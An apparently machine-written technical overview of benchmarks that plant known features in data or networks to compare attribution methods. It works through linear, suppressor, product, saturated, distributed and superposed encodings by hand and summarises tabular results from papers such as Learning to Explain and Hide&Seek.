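# Planted-feature benchmarks that vary how a feature is encoded to compare attribution methods

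## What is planted, what varies and what is scored

A planted-feature benchmark tests attribution methods, which score how much each input, internal unit, direction or weight contributed to a neural network's output. The experimenter puts a feature into the data or the network, fixing its place and role in advance, and then checks which methods find it. Some of these benchmarks also vary the feature's encoding, the rule for writing its value into the inputs or into the activations (the numbers a network computes in its layers). The experimenter can then study which methods fail on which encodings, and why.

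Such tests are needed because attribution methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods explain the same prediction in conflicting ways. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. The team then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that rated criminal defendants from seven facts about them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. On photographs, the pixel rankings from two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001.

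Nobody knows which features the network really uses, so nobody can settle such a dispute by pointing to them. A common substitute is to delete the top-scored feature and see whether the output changes. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case where this goes wrong. If either of two active inputs is enough to trigger the output, deleting one changes nothing, and the deleted input is wrongly judged useless.

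Planting a feature gives the experimenter a known answer to check attribution methods against. For example, the experimenter can make the label depend on 5 of 20 inputs and fill the other 15 with noise. The experimenter then gets a network to use the feature, either by training it on that data or by setting its weights by hand. Finally, the experimenter scores the inputs with each method and compares the scores with the known answer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces a gradient-based method for tabular data, follows these steps with one network design on a linear rule, a sparse nonlinear rule and a rule with interactions.

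A benchmark that plants only sums of inputs can't show whether an attribution method misses products, which is a reason to vary the rule that relates the inputs to the target. Suppose a target depends on two independent inputs, each averaging zero. If the target is their sum, each input alone helps predict it. If the target is their product, the expected target given x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero for every value of x₁. The same holds for x₂, so a method that examines one input at a time finds no effect on the expected target, even though both inputs matter as much as they do in the sum. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds synthetic data around such product terms.

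### Four families of encoding

In a **linear encoding**, the feature's value is a weighted sum of inputs or activations. Inside a network, the weights on the activations form a vector d, which is the feature's direction.

In a **nonlinear encoding**, no weighted sum reveals the feature, and reading it takes a product, a square, a distance or something similar. Whether a point lies inside a circle is an example. The data need enough distinct values for a curve to show up, though. On a column with only two values every curve is a straight line, as *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* points out, so a table made mostly of yes/no columns cannot separate methods that differ in how they fit curves. (Two yes/no columns can still combine nonlinearly, through a product or an exclusive-or.)

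A **distributed encoding** spreads the feature over many units, each carrying a small part. If a hundred units each hold a hundredth of the value, deleting one barely changes the output. A weighted sum over all hundred may recover the value exactly, so a feature can be both distributed and linear.

In **superposition**, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Write the activation as a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, where cⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ its direction, of length one. Reading feature i along its own direction then gives

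dᵢ·a = cᵢ + Σ cⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The sum on the right is interference, the false signal that other features add to the readout. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, and a feature overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.15 on average. At that overlap, a neighbour at strength 5 would add 0.75 to a feature's reading even if the feature were absent.

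### The methods under test

The simplest family is gradient saliency, which takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input or activation. This measures how strongly the output changes when that input or activation changes slightly. Common variants multiply the derivative by the input or, in SmoothGrad, average it over noisy copies of the input.

Path methods collect gradients between two points instead of at one. Integrated gradients, the standard example, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

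IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between baseline and input.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding features. The exact calculation covers every subset of features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), so the SHAP methods approximate it. The calculation also requires choosing a replacement for each absent feature, which can be a fixed value, a random draw from the data, or a guess based on the features that remain.

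Ablation replaces an input or activation with a neutral value and records the change in output, f(x) − f(x without S) for a set S of inputs. Patching does the same with a value from another run of the network. LIME, a related method included in many comparisons, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores.

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a given feature from them, so the experimenter has to choose the feature first. An SAE is trained without feature labels to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The weights are called latents.

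*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) shows that perturbations, gradients and linear approximations are used to study both inputs and internal components. But outputs are not interchangeable just because they come from the same technique. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) distinguishes what each kind of evidence supports: a probe shows that a feature can be decoded from a layer, an ablation shows the effect of one particular intervention, and an SAE provides a sparse basis without showing that it is the only one. If a network carries a feature it never uses, a probe may find it while ablation correctly shows no effect.

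### Whose truth?

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two answers a benchmark might treat as correct. Data ground truth is the set of features that determine the label by the construction of the dataset. Model ground truth is the set of features the tested network uses, including any it should not use.

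Model ground truth and data ground truth can differ even when the network does its job perfectly. Let x₁ be signal plus noise, let x₂ be that same noise, and let the label depend on the signal alone. A sensible network computes x₁ − x₂. The second input is called a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the label on its own but helps cancel the noise in the first. It matters as much as x₁ under model ground truth but is irrelevant under data ground truth. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, use the data standard and count importance given to features with no statistical relationship to the target as a false positive. The same attribution score can therefore be right in one benchmark and wrong in another. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that Shapley values involve the same choice in how they treat missing features,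 and argue that the choice depends on the application. Different choices work better in their two examples, credit scoring and biological discovery.

A benchmark can give misleading results if it substitutes data ground truth for model ground truth without checking that they match. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that even 100% accuracy on a dataset does not prove that the network learned the intended rule, since several rules may fit equally well and a network may ignore part of its planted feature. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, whose computations are known. This makes the results less general, and *AttributionLab* cautions that a verdict based only on designed networks might be biased.

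Another option is to train the network normally and measure what it uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one component of a synthetic input at a time, in settings where removal leaves no artefacts, and take the change in output as the true importance. But this is the same formula that ablation methods use, so an ablation method that removes the same components in the same way gets a perfect score by definition. The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* similarly favours methods that multiply inputs by gradients, because its true attribution for nonlinear rules is the input times the derivative of the true scoring function.

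Some of this is unavoidable, because "how much did each feature contribute?" has no single answer. For the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) and gives it all to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0), and both results are correct. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that most disagreement comes from differences in how methods measure effects, not in their quality. If that is right, a planted feature cannot show that one method is the true measure of importance. It can still catch plain errors, because which features matter is a more clear-cut question than how much each one matters. Zhou and colleagues observe that although LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, both would be undeniably wrong to highlight features the network completely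 ignores.

### Synthetic and semi-synthetic testbeds

In a fully synthetic testbed, the experimenter generates everything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations without a language model. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) adds a short telltale pattern to a background signal and records its position as the correct answer.

A semi-synthetic testbed plants the feature in existing material, such as an image or a pretrained network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) lays circles, squares and triangles over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Since the scenery does not predict the class, any importance assigned to it counts as an error. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trains decision rules into a pretrained language model. Such testbeds are more realistic than fully synthetic ones but give the experimenter less control, because real photographs and pretrained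 networks contain features that nobody planted.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with those leftovers in 2021 by taking photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigning the labels by coin flip, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. Then they altered the images in one of the new classes, for example with a watermark or a shift in hue. In general, if each label survives with probability r, a two-class classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% for a coin flip. A network that scores 95% must therefore be using the alteration. This argument depends on the reassignment. The team also checked an earlier dog-versus-bird dataset whose backgrounds matched the labels perfectly, and found that a network trained on it could classify well from the background alone or from the animal alone, so the "correct" attribution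 was not guaranteed.

They trained 100 networks this way, using five kinds of alteration, and 70 passed 95% accuracy. For these 70, an attribution method should place nearly all the importance inside the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image and a random map would score 40%. The team also rewrote beer reviews so that only the articles "a" and "the" indicated the label. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, which some researchers read as a measure of importance.

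SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of alteration. This is only weak evidence that the form of a feature matters, because a watermark and a hue shift differ in many ways besides how they encode the label.

### Four kinds of score

The easiest score to picture is the rank of the planted features when all features are sorted by importance. *Learning to Explain* (2018) reports the median of these ranks. With four planted features, a perfect method ranks them 1 to 4, so the median is 2.5. Because the score depends only on order, it can be used to compare methods that measure importance in different units.

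Precision among the top-scored features is the share of a method's selected features that are relevant. If 8 of the 10 highest-scored pixels lie inside the watermark, precision is 0.8. Recall is the share of relevant features that the method selected. Zhou and colleagues use both because a method could achieve perfect recall by selecting everything. Their measure for images is similar but adds up importance instead of counting features, dividing the total inside the planted region by the total for the whole image.

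Methods that return directions are naturally scored by how closely those directions match the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the match with absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They pair learned and true directions one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then average over the pairs. A latent with a well-aligned direction can still activate on the wrong inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a companion score that uses F1, a combination of precision and recall, to check whether each latent is active on the same inputs as its matching feature.

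The last kind of score is accuracy in predicting the model's behaviour. Zhong and colleagues give a language-model agent ten inputs with the network's decisions, plus the output of one attribution method on those inputs, and ask it to predict the decisions on 90 other inputs. The baseline is an agent that sees only the ten examples. This score comes closest to what a user of these methods wants, but it depends on the agent as well as the method, because a method gets no credit for a correct signal that the agent cannot turn into a rule. The team therefore also checks whether the agent's rule names the right input fields, which takes much less information than getting every threshold right.

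## Six encodings worked by hand

Attribution methods disagree even on functions small enough to work out on paper. Each of the six functions below represents one way of encoding a feature. Because the functions are known exactly, a strange score can't result from a badly trained network.

### The formulas

Let f be the function and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input. Five methods score input i as follows, with a baseline of zero:

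- Gradient: ∂f/∂xᵢ at x.
- Gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x.
- Integrated gradients: xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) dα.
- Single-unit ablation: f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0).
- Shapley value: Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of inputs that leave out i. Here v(S) is the output when the inputs in S keep their values and all others are zero.

With two inputs the Shapley sum has only two terms:

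φ₁ = ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(0, x₂)] + ½[f(x₁, 0) − f(0, 0)].

Clark and colleagues describe zero as a common baseline. The plain gradient needs no baseline. Gradient times input always uses a baseline of zero, because it is a first-order estimate of the change in output from setting the input to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out.

The four methods that use a baseline all credit x₁ with x₁ times a slope, the rate at which the output rises with x₁, but they take the slope in different places. For two positive inputs, draw a rectangle with the baseline at its lower left corner and x at its upper right. Gradient times input takes the slope at the upper right corner, and integrated gradients averages it along the diagonal. Ablation averages it along the top edge, where x₂ keeps its value while x₁ grows from zero. The Shapley value averages it over the top and bottom edges together. *Towards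 better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) rewrites ablation as an average slope, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) draws the paths for the Shapley value and integrated gradients.

### Linear: f = x₁

Suppose the function ignores a second input, x₂. Its slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂ everywhere, so the gradient at x = (2, 5) is (1, 0). The other four methods all give the same result, (2, 0), because the slope is constant.

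The plain gradient can still rank inputs differently from the other methods. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose total value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more value in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so the first contributed more. Both rankings are right, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, while the other methods divide the actual output among the inputs.

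Shapley values can also give credit to an input that f = x₁ doesn't use if the researcher defines absence differently. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data, both average zero, and x = (2, 2). One version of the method defines v(S) as the expected output given the inputs in S, so knowing x₂ alone makes the expected output 2. Adding x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and adding it second changes nothing. The average of these two changes is 1, so x₂ gets half the credit.

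Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this in practice with a linear model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the expected-output version of Shapley values gave them non-zero scores, while the fixed-baseline version gave them zero.

### Suppressor: f = x₁ − x₂

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses suppressor variables in a two-input classification task. In the simplest form of the task, taken from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, the inputs are x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where the signal z is 1 or −1 and d is an independent disturbance. The function f = x₁ − x₂ therefore recovers z exactly.

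Let z = 1 and d = 2. Then x = (3, 2) and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives 3 and −2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the gradient is constant. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output from 1 to −2, so its ablation score is 3. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 3, so its score is −2. The Shapley value of x₂ is ½(1 − 3) + ½(−2 − 0) = −2, which leaves 3 for x₁.

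So every method credits x₂, which contains no information about z. Crediting it is an error under data ground truth but not under model ground truth. The scores also depend more on the disturbance than on the signal. With d = 20 they become 21 and −20, while z and the output are still 1.

Ignoring low-ranked inputs doesn't reliably remove the suppressor. In the general version of the task, both inputs contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor, x₂, a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the magnitude of x₁'s, so it comes first when inputs are ranked by gradient.

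Wilming and colleagues show that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients also assign importance to the suppressor. Their printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which do not follow from their definition. For a linear function, the method multiplies each weight by the input's difference from its baseline. Their conclusion still holds with the corrected formula, except when x₂ equals its baseline value.

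A few methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One is the activation pattern, which scores each input by its covariance with the output. The covariance of x₂ with f equals the covariance of d with z, which is 0. The covariance of x₁ with f is the variance of z, which is 1. Wilming and colleagues say such methods succeed because they explicitly use the training data's statistics, including its correlations.

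Using those statistics isn't enough by itself to bring the credit for x₂ to zero, though. If d is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the expected value of z is tanh(3/4) ≈ 0.64 given x₁ = 3 alone, 0 given x₂ alone, and 1 given both. In the expected-output version of the Shapley value, x₂ then gets ½(1 − 0.64) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.18, which is much less than before, and x₁ gets 0.82.

### Product: f = x₁x₂

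Now let each input be 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The product is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, which Clark and colleagues use in one of their image datasets.

The slope in x₁ is x₂. Its size is therefore 1 at every data point, and the gradient at any one of them correctly shows that x₁ matters. But the slope is positive at two points and negative at the other two, so its average is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0. The same holds for x₂. Both inputs therefore appear useless if a researcher averages the signed gradients over the dataset, but both score 1 if the researcher takes absolute values first.

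Gradient times input, evaluated at a single point, assigns x₁ · x₂ = f to each input. Ablation does too, because setting either input to zero makes the product zero. Under each method, the two attributions therefore sum to twice the output. For integrated gradients, the slope in x₁ at the point αx is αx₂, which averages x₂/2 along the path, so x₁ gets x₁x₂/2. The Shapley value of x₁ is ½(x₁x₂ − 0) + ½(0 − 0), which is also half the output.

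Feng and colleagues prove that Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on a plain product of any number of inputs, whatever the baseline. They can disagree on other interactions. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, while integrated gradients gives ⅓ and ⅔.

The choice of baseline can reduce both inputs' attributions to zero. A researcher might use (−1, −1) because zero is not a possible input here. The product is 1 at both (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so there is no change in output to divide between the inputs. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages zero along the path from −1 to 1, so integrated gradients gives x₁ zero, and likewise x₂. The Shapley value of x₁ is ½(1 − (−1)) + ½(−1 − 1) = 0, and x₂ gets the same.

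A linear probe trained in the usual way, with logistic regression, does no better than chance. The product is uncorrelated with x₁ and with x₂, so the best fit has all weights at zero and predicts 50% for every point. This result depends on the training objective as well as the encoding, since a hand-drawn line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly.

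These scores depend on the formula x₁x₂, not just its values on the data, so two networks that agree on every example in a dataset can have different correct attributions. For example, the function |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which a small network can compute, matches the product at all four points. But at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input 1 instead of ½, because this function is −1 at the baseline, where the product is 0.

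### Saturation: f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

This function rises with the sum of its inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network of this kind in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to motivate their attribution method, DeepLIFT. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at (1, 1), so the inputs clearly changed the output.

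The gradient is (0, 0) because the sum is already above 1, so gradient times input is also zero. Ablation gives zero to both inputs too, since f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are still 1.

The integrated gradients path runs through the points (α, α), where the inputs sum to 2α. The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α = ½ and 0 afterwards, so it averages ½ and each input gets ½. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the plain gradient uses only the slope at α = 1, the end of the path. The Shapley value of x₁ is ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, because adding x₁ second leaves the output at 1, while adding it first raises the output from 0 to 1.

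The gradient and ablation both give zero here, but for different reasons. The gradient is zero because the function is flat at (1, 1). Ablation gives zero because of the redundancy that Zhou and colleagues warned of, and removing both inputs together would show the full effect of 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-input version, equivalent to min(1, x), at x = 2. The gradient is still zero there, but ablation gives the right answer, f(2) − f(0) = 1.

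The agreement between integrated gradients and the Shapley value depends partly on the choice of input. At (1, 3), the sum along the path is 4α, which reaches 1 at α = ¼, so integrated gradients gives 1 · ¼ = ¼ to x₁ and 3 · ¼ = ¾ to x₂. The Shapley values are still ½ and ½, since either input is enough on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues find a similar disagreement on min(x₁, x₂) and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

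### Distributed: one direction over 100 units

The inputs to f are the activations a of 100 units inside a network, and the feature's direction d has 0.1 in every entry. The length of d is 1, because 100 · 0.1² = 1. A feature of strength 1 sets every unit to 0.1, so the readout f = d·a is the sum of 100 terms of 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, which is 1.

Each unit has a gradient of 0.1, and the other four methods each give it 0.01, or 1% of the output. If the researcher instead scores the direction d as a whole, d gets credit for the entire output. Removing d from the activation takes the output from 1 to 0, and the slope of f along d is d·d = 1. In coordinates where d is one of the axes, the function is f = x₁ again.

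Each single-unit score is correct, and the 100 scores add up to the right total, but ranking the units by score can mislead. For example, if a minor feature in one extra unit contributes 0.05 to the output, that unit ranks first. Its score is five times that of any other unit, even though the spread-out feature contributes 20 times as much in total.

Ablation does worse when the output has a threshold. Let the output be 1 if d·a is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Removing one unit lowers d·a to 0.99, but the output stays at 1 until 50 units are removed. Single-unit ablation therefore gives every unit a score of zero, while the Shapley value still gives each unit 0.01, because the units are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1.

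Ancona and colleagues saw something like this in a network trained on handwritten digits. When they deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them, the ranking from single-pixel ablation changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that the white pixels in the middle of the image may each matter little alone but a lot together. One number per input is too little information to describe such interactions, and they also prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and ablation cannot predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the network behaves linearly.

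### Superposed: three features in two dimensions

Place three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The three features are unit vectors pointing from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners, so any two have a dot product of −½. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store features in fewer dimensions than there were features. *Toy Models of Superposition*, their paper, describes this triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features.

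When feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the other two are absent, a = d₁. Reading each feature along its own direction gives 1, −½ and −½, where the last two values are interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these readouts into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three feature values exactly from two dimensions.

This works because only one feature is active and all the interference is negative. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU both active features appear at half strength. With all three active, the vectors cancel, so a is zero and every readout is zero. Elhage and colleagues found that five features in a plane can form a pentagon, where neighbours have a dot product of about 0.31. One active feature then gives its neighbours readouts of 0.31, and a ReLU doesn't remove this positive interference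 unless the network first subtracts a constant. Subtracting 0.31 removes the false signal but also reduces the true readout to 0.69, so the network needs larger weights to compensate.

We can test how the attribution methods handle interference by scoring the three features as inputs to the readout of feature 2. This readout is c₂ − ½c₁ − ½c₃, where cⱼ is the strength of feature j. When only feature 1 is active, the gradient is (−½, 1, −½), and the other methods all give (−½, 0, 0). These scores attribute an effect to feature 1 on a readout meant for feature 2. They describe the arithmetic correctly, but a user would be wrong to treat the readout as a clean measure of feature 2. After the ReLU, the output and all the scores are zero.

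The ReLU can also hide a feature that is present. Let c = (1, 0.4, 0). The readout of feature 2 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The gradient is zero, and integrated gradients is also zero because the readout is negative along the whole path from the baseline. Under ablation, removing feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.4, so feature 1 scores −0.4, but feature 2 still scores 0. The Shapley values are −0.2 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 2. Of the five methods, only the Shapley value gives nonzero scores to both the hidden feature and the one that hides it.

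### Where gradients fail

Nonlinearity alone doesn't explain why gradients miss some of these features. The product is as nonlinear as the saturated sum, but its gradient has size 1 at every data point and vanishes only when averaged with its signs. Signed averaging also cancels the slope of x₁², which is 2x₁, over symmetric data, and the gradient of a feature that a network stores in the size of a projection. The saturated sum has a slope of 1 in both inputs at (0.2, 0.3), but its gradient fails at (1, 1) because the function is flat there. The distributed feature is linear, and the gradient along the right direction detects it, but the feature looks negligible when the units are scored one at a time.

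These faults need different repairs. Taking absolute values before averaging fixes the cancellation for the product but doesn't help in a flat region, where all the values are zero. Integrating along a path helps with saturation if part of the path has a slope. It doesn't fix the averaging problem, because the integrated gradients of the product are each half the output and also cancel over the data. It doesn't help with single units either, which still get 1% each. Scoring whole directions solves this last problem, but only if the direction is known or can be found.

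The table gives the scores for all six functions, with inputs in order and a baseline of zero.

| Encoding | Output and point | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x₁ at (2, 5) | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Suppressor | x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2) | 1, −1 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| Product | x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
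| Saturation | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Distributed, each unit | d·a at strength 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Distributed, whole direction | d·a at strength 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Superposed, before ReLU | readout of feature 2, only feature 1 active | −½, 1, −½ | −½, 0, 0 | −½, 0, 0 | −½, 0, 0 | −½, 0, 0 |
| Superposed, after ReLU | readout of feature 2, only feature 1 active | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

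## Tabular data with product, radial, additive and switched rules

A benchmark on tabular data can use formulas as simple as those above but let a network learn them from examples. This approach began with *Learning to Explain*, the 2018 paper that introduced the attribution method L2X. The paper tests L2X and five other methods on four synthetic datasets, each with ten inputs, of which between two and five affect the label.

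### Four rules on ten inputs

The label Y is 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is e^U/(1 + e^U), where U depends on the dataset:

- Product, which the paper calls XOR: U = X₁X₂.
- Radial, or "orange skin": U = X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄² − 4.
- Additive: U = −100 sin(2X₁) + 2|X₂| + X₃ + e^(−X₄).
- Switched: X₁ comes with equal chance from a bell curve centred at 3 or one centred at −3. One centre means that X₂ to X₅ set the label by the radial rule, and the other means that X₆ to X₉ set it by the additive rule.

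All inputs except the switch are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the radial dataset, called "orange skin" for its shape, a label of 1 is more likely outside a sphere of radius 2.

The paper is inconsistent about the switch. Its description of the data pairs the centre at 3 with the radial rule, but its list of true inputs pairs the centre at −3 with the radial inputs, 1 to 5. The score is the median rank of the true inputs, so a perfect method gets 3 when five inputs matter. If the scoring had used the wrong list, a perfect method would get 7 or 8, worse than the 5.5 average for a random ordering. L2X came first on this dataset, which is hard to explain if the lists were swapped, so the error is probably only in the text. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) reuses the four rules with X₁₀ as the switch and contains a similar error. Its list of relevant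 inputs reverses the two cases and names input 9 as the switch.

For each dataset, the L2X team trained a network with three hidden layers and ranked the inputs with six methods: the size of the gradient (saliency), gradient times input, DeepLIFT, SHAP, LIME and L2X. L2X trains two more networks together. One selects a fixed number of inputs from each row of data, and the other predicts the original network's output from those inputs, with the rest set to zero. Because they are trained together, the first network learns to select inputs that allow the second to predict well.

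The paper presents the scores as box plots and describes the outcome in words:

| Rule | Inputs that matter | Perfect median rank | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2 | 1.5 | DeepLIFT, SHAP and L2X best |
| Radial | 4 | 2.5 | All near optimal, L2X and LIME most stable |
| Additive | 4 | 2.5 | L2X best |
| Switched | 5 | 3 | L2X best |

The radial rule is nonlinear, but every method found its inputs. Each squared term has slope 2Xᵢ, which is zero only at Xᵢ = 0 and doesn't depend on the other inputs.

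L2X's lead on the last two rules calls for some caution, because the results come from the paper that introduced L2X, and the method was given the number of inputs to select. The median rank can also hide a missed input. If a method ranks four of the five true inputs 1 to 4 and puts the switch last, at 10, the median is still 3, the same as for a perfect ranking.

### Flat regions in the additive rule

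The sine term in the additive rule is much larger than the other three terms. At X₁ = 0.5 it is −84, while the others add up to about 3 on average. The probability of a 1 is then around 10⁻³⁵, and ordinary changes in X₂, X₃ or X₄ make no visible difference. The sine term exceeds 20 in absolute value for about 87% of rows, so the output is flat for most of the data.

Lemhadri and colleagues isolated this problem by removing the trained network and applying the attribution methods directly to the true probability formula, and also to a nearest-neighbour model that used only the relevant inputs. Gradients and a method that changes one input at a time did particularly badly on the additive rule. The researchers blame regions where all nearby predictions are numerically equal to 1.

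The slope of the probability P with respect to any input is P(1 − P) times the slope of U. This factor is the same for every input, so in exact arithmetic it doesn't change the order of the slopes. But a computer rounds 1 − 10⁻³⁵ to 1, so the computed slopes are exactly zero for true and false inputs alike. Taking the gradient of U instead of P would avoid this.

It wouldn't help a trained network as much, because the labels in the flat regions contain almost no information about X₂, X₃ and X₄. A classifier that used X₁ alone could get over 95% of the labels right. *Learning to Explain* infers from the network's error rate that the network captured the important inputs, but the error rate is weak evidence of that for this rule.

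The dataset people used may also be less nonlinear than its formula. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, point out that the published L2X code has sin(0.2X₁) where the paper has sin(2X₁). Over the usual range of X₁, sin(0.2X₁) is nearly linear, so the biggest term in the code is roughly −20X₁. This term still exceeds 5 in absolute value for about 80% of rows, so large flat regions remain.

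RbX handles flat regions by using points further away. It approximates the region around a point where the prediction stays similar, and scores each input by how far it must move to leave that region. This also helps with products. For x₁x₂ at (0, 0), both gradients are zero, and changing either input alone never changes the output. RbX uses points where both inputs have changed, and finds an escape distance of about 1.4 for each. In the RbX paper's tests, it recovered the most relevant inputs under all four rules and was perfect on all but the switched one.

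### The same rules in 2026

INVASE, a 2018 method that selects inputs much as L2X does but also chooses how many, came with a revised set of datasets that later papers adopted. Ellinson and colleagues use them to compare eight algorithms, including their own, Hide&Seek. There are eleven normal inputs, and the probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^U):

- Syn1: U = X₁X₂.
- Syn2: U = X₃² + X₄² + X₅² + X₆² − 4.
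- Syn3: U = −10 sin(0.2X₇) + |X₈| + X₉ + e^(−X₁₀) − 2.4.
- Syn4: Syn1 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise Syn2.
- Syn5: Syn1 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise Syn3.
- Syn6: Syn2 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise Syn3.

Syn3 is gentler than the original additive rule. Its first term is roughly −2X₇, so it no longer drowns out the others.

The table gives each method's true-positive rate (recall), followed by its false-discovery rate (the share of selected inputs that were irrelevant). Each percentage is the median of 20 runs with 10,000 training rows.

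| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| REAL-x | 100 / 9 | 100 / 4 | 82 / 1 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| SHAP | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
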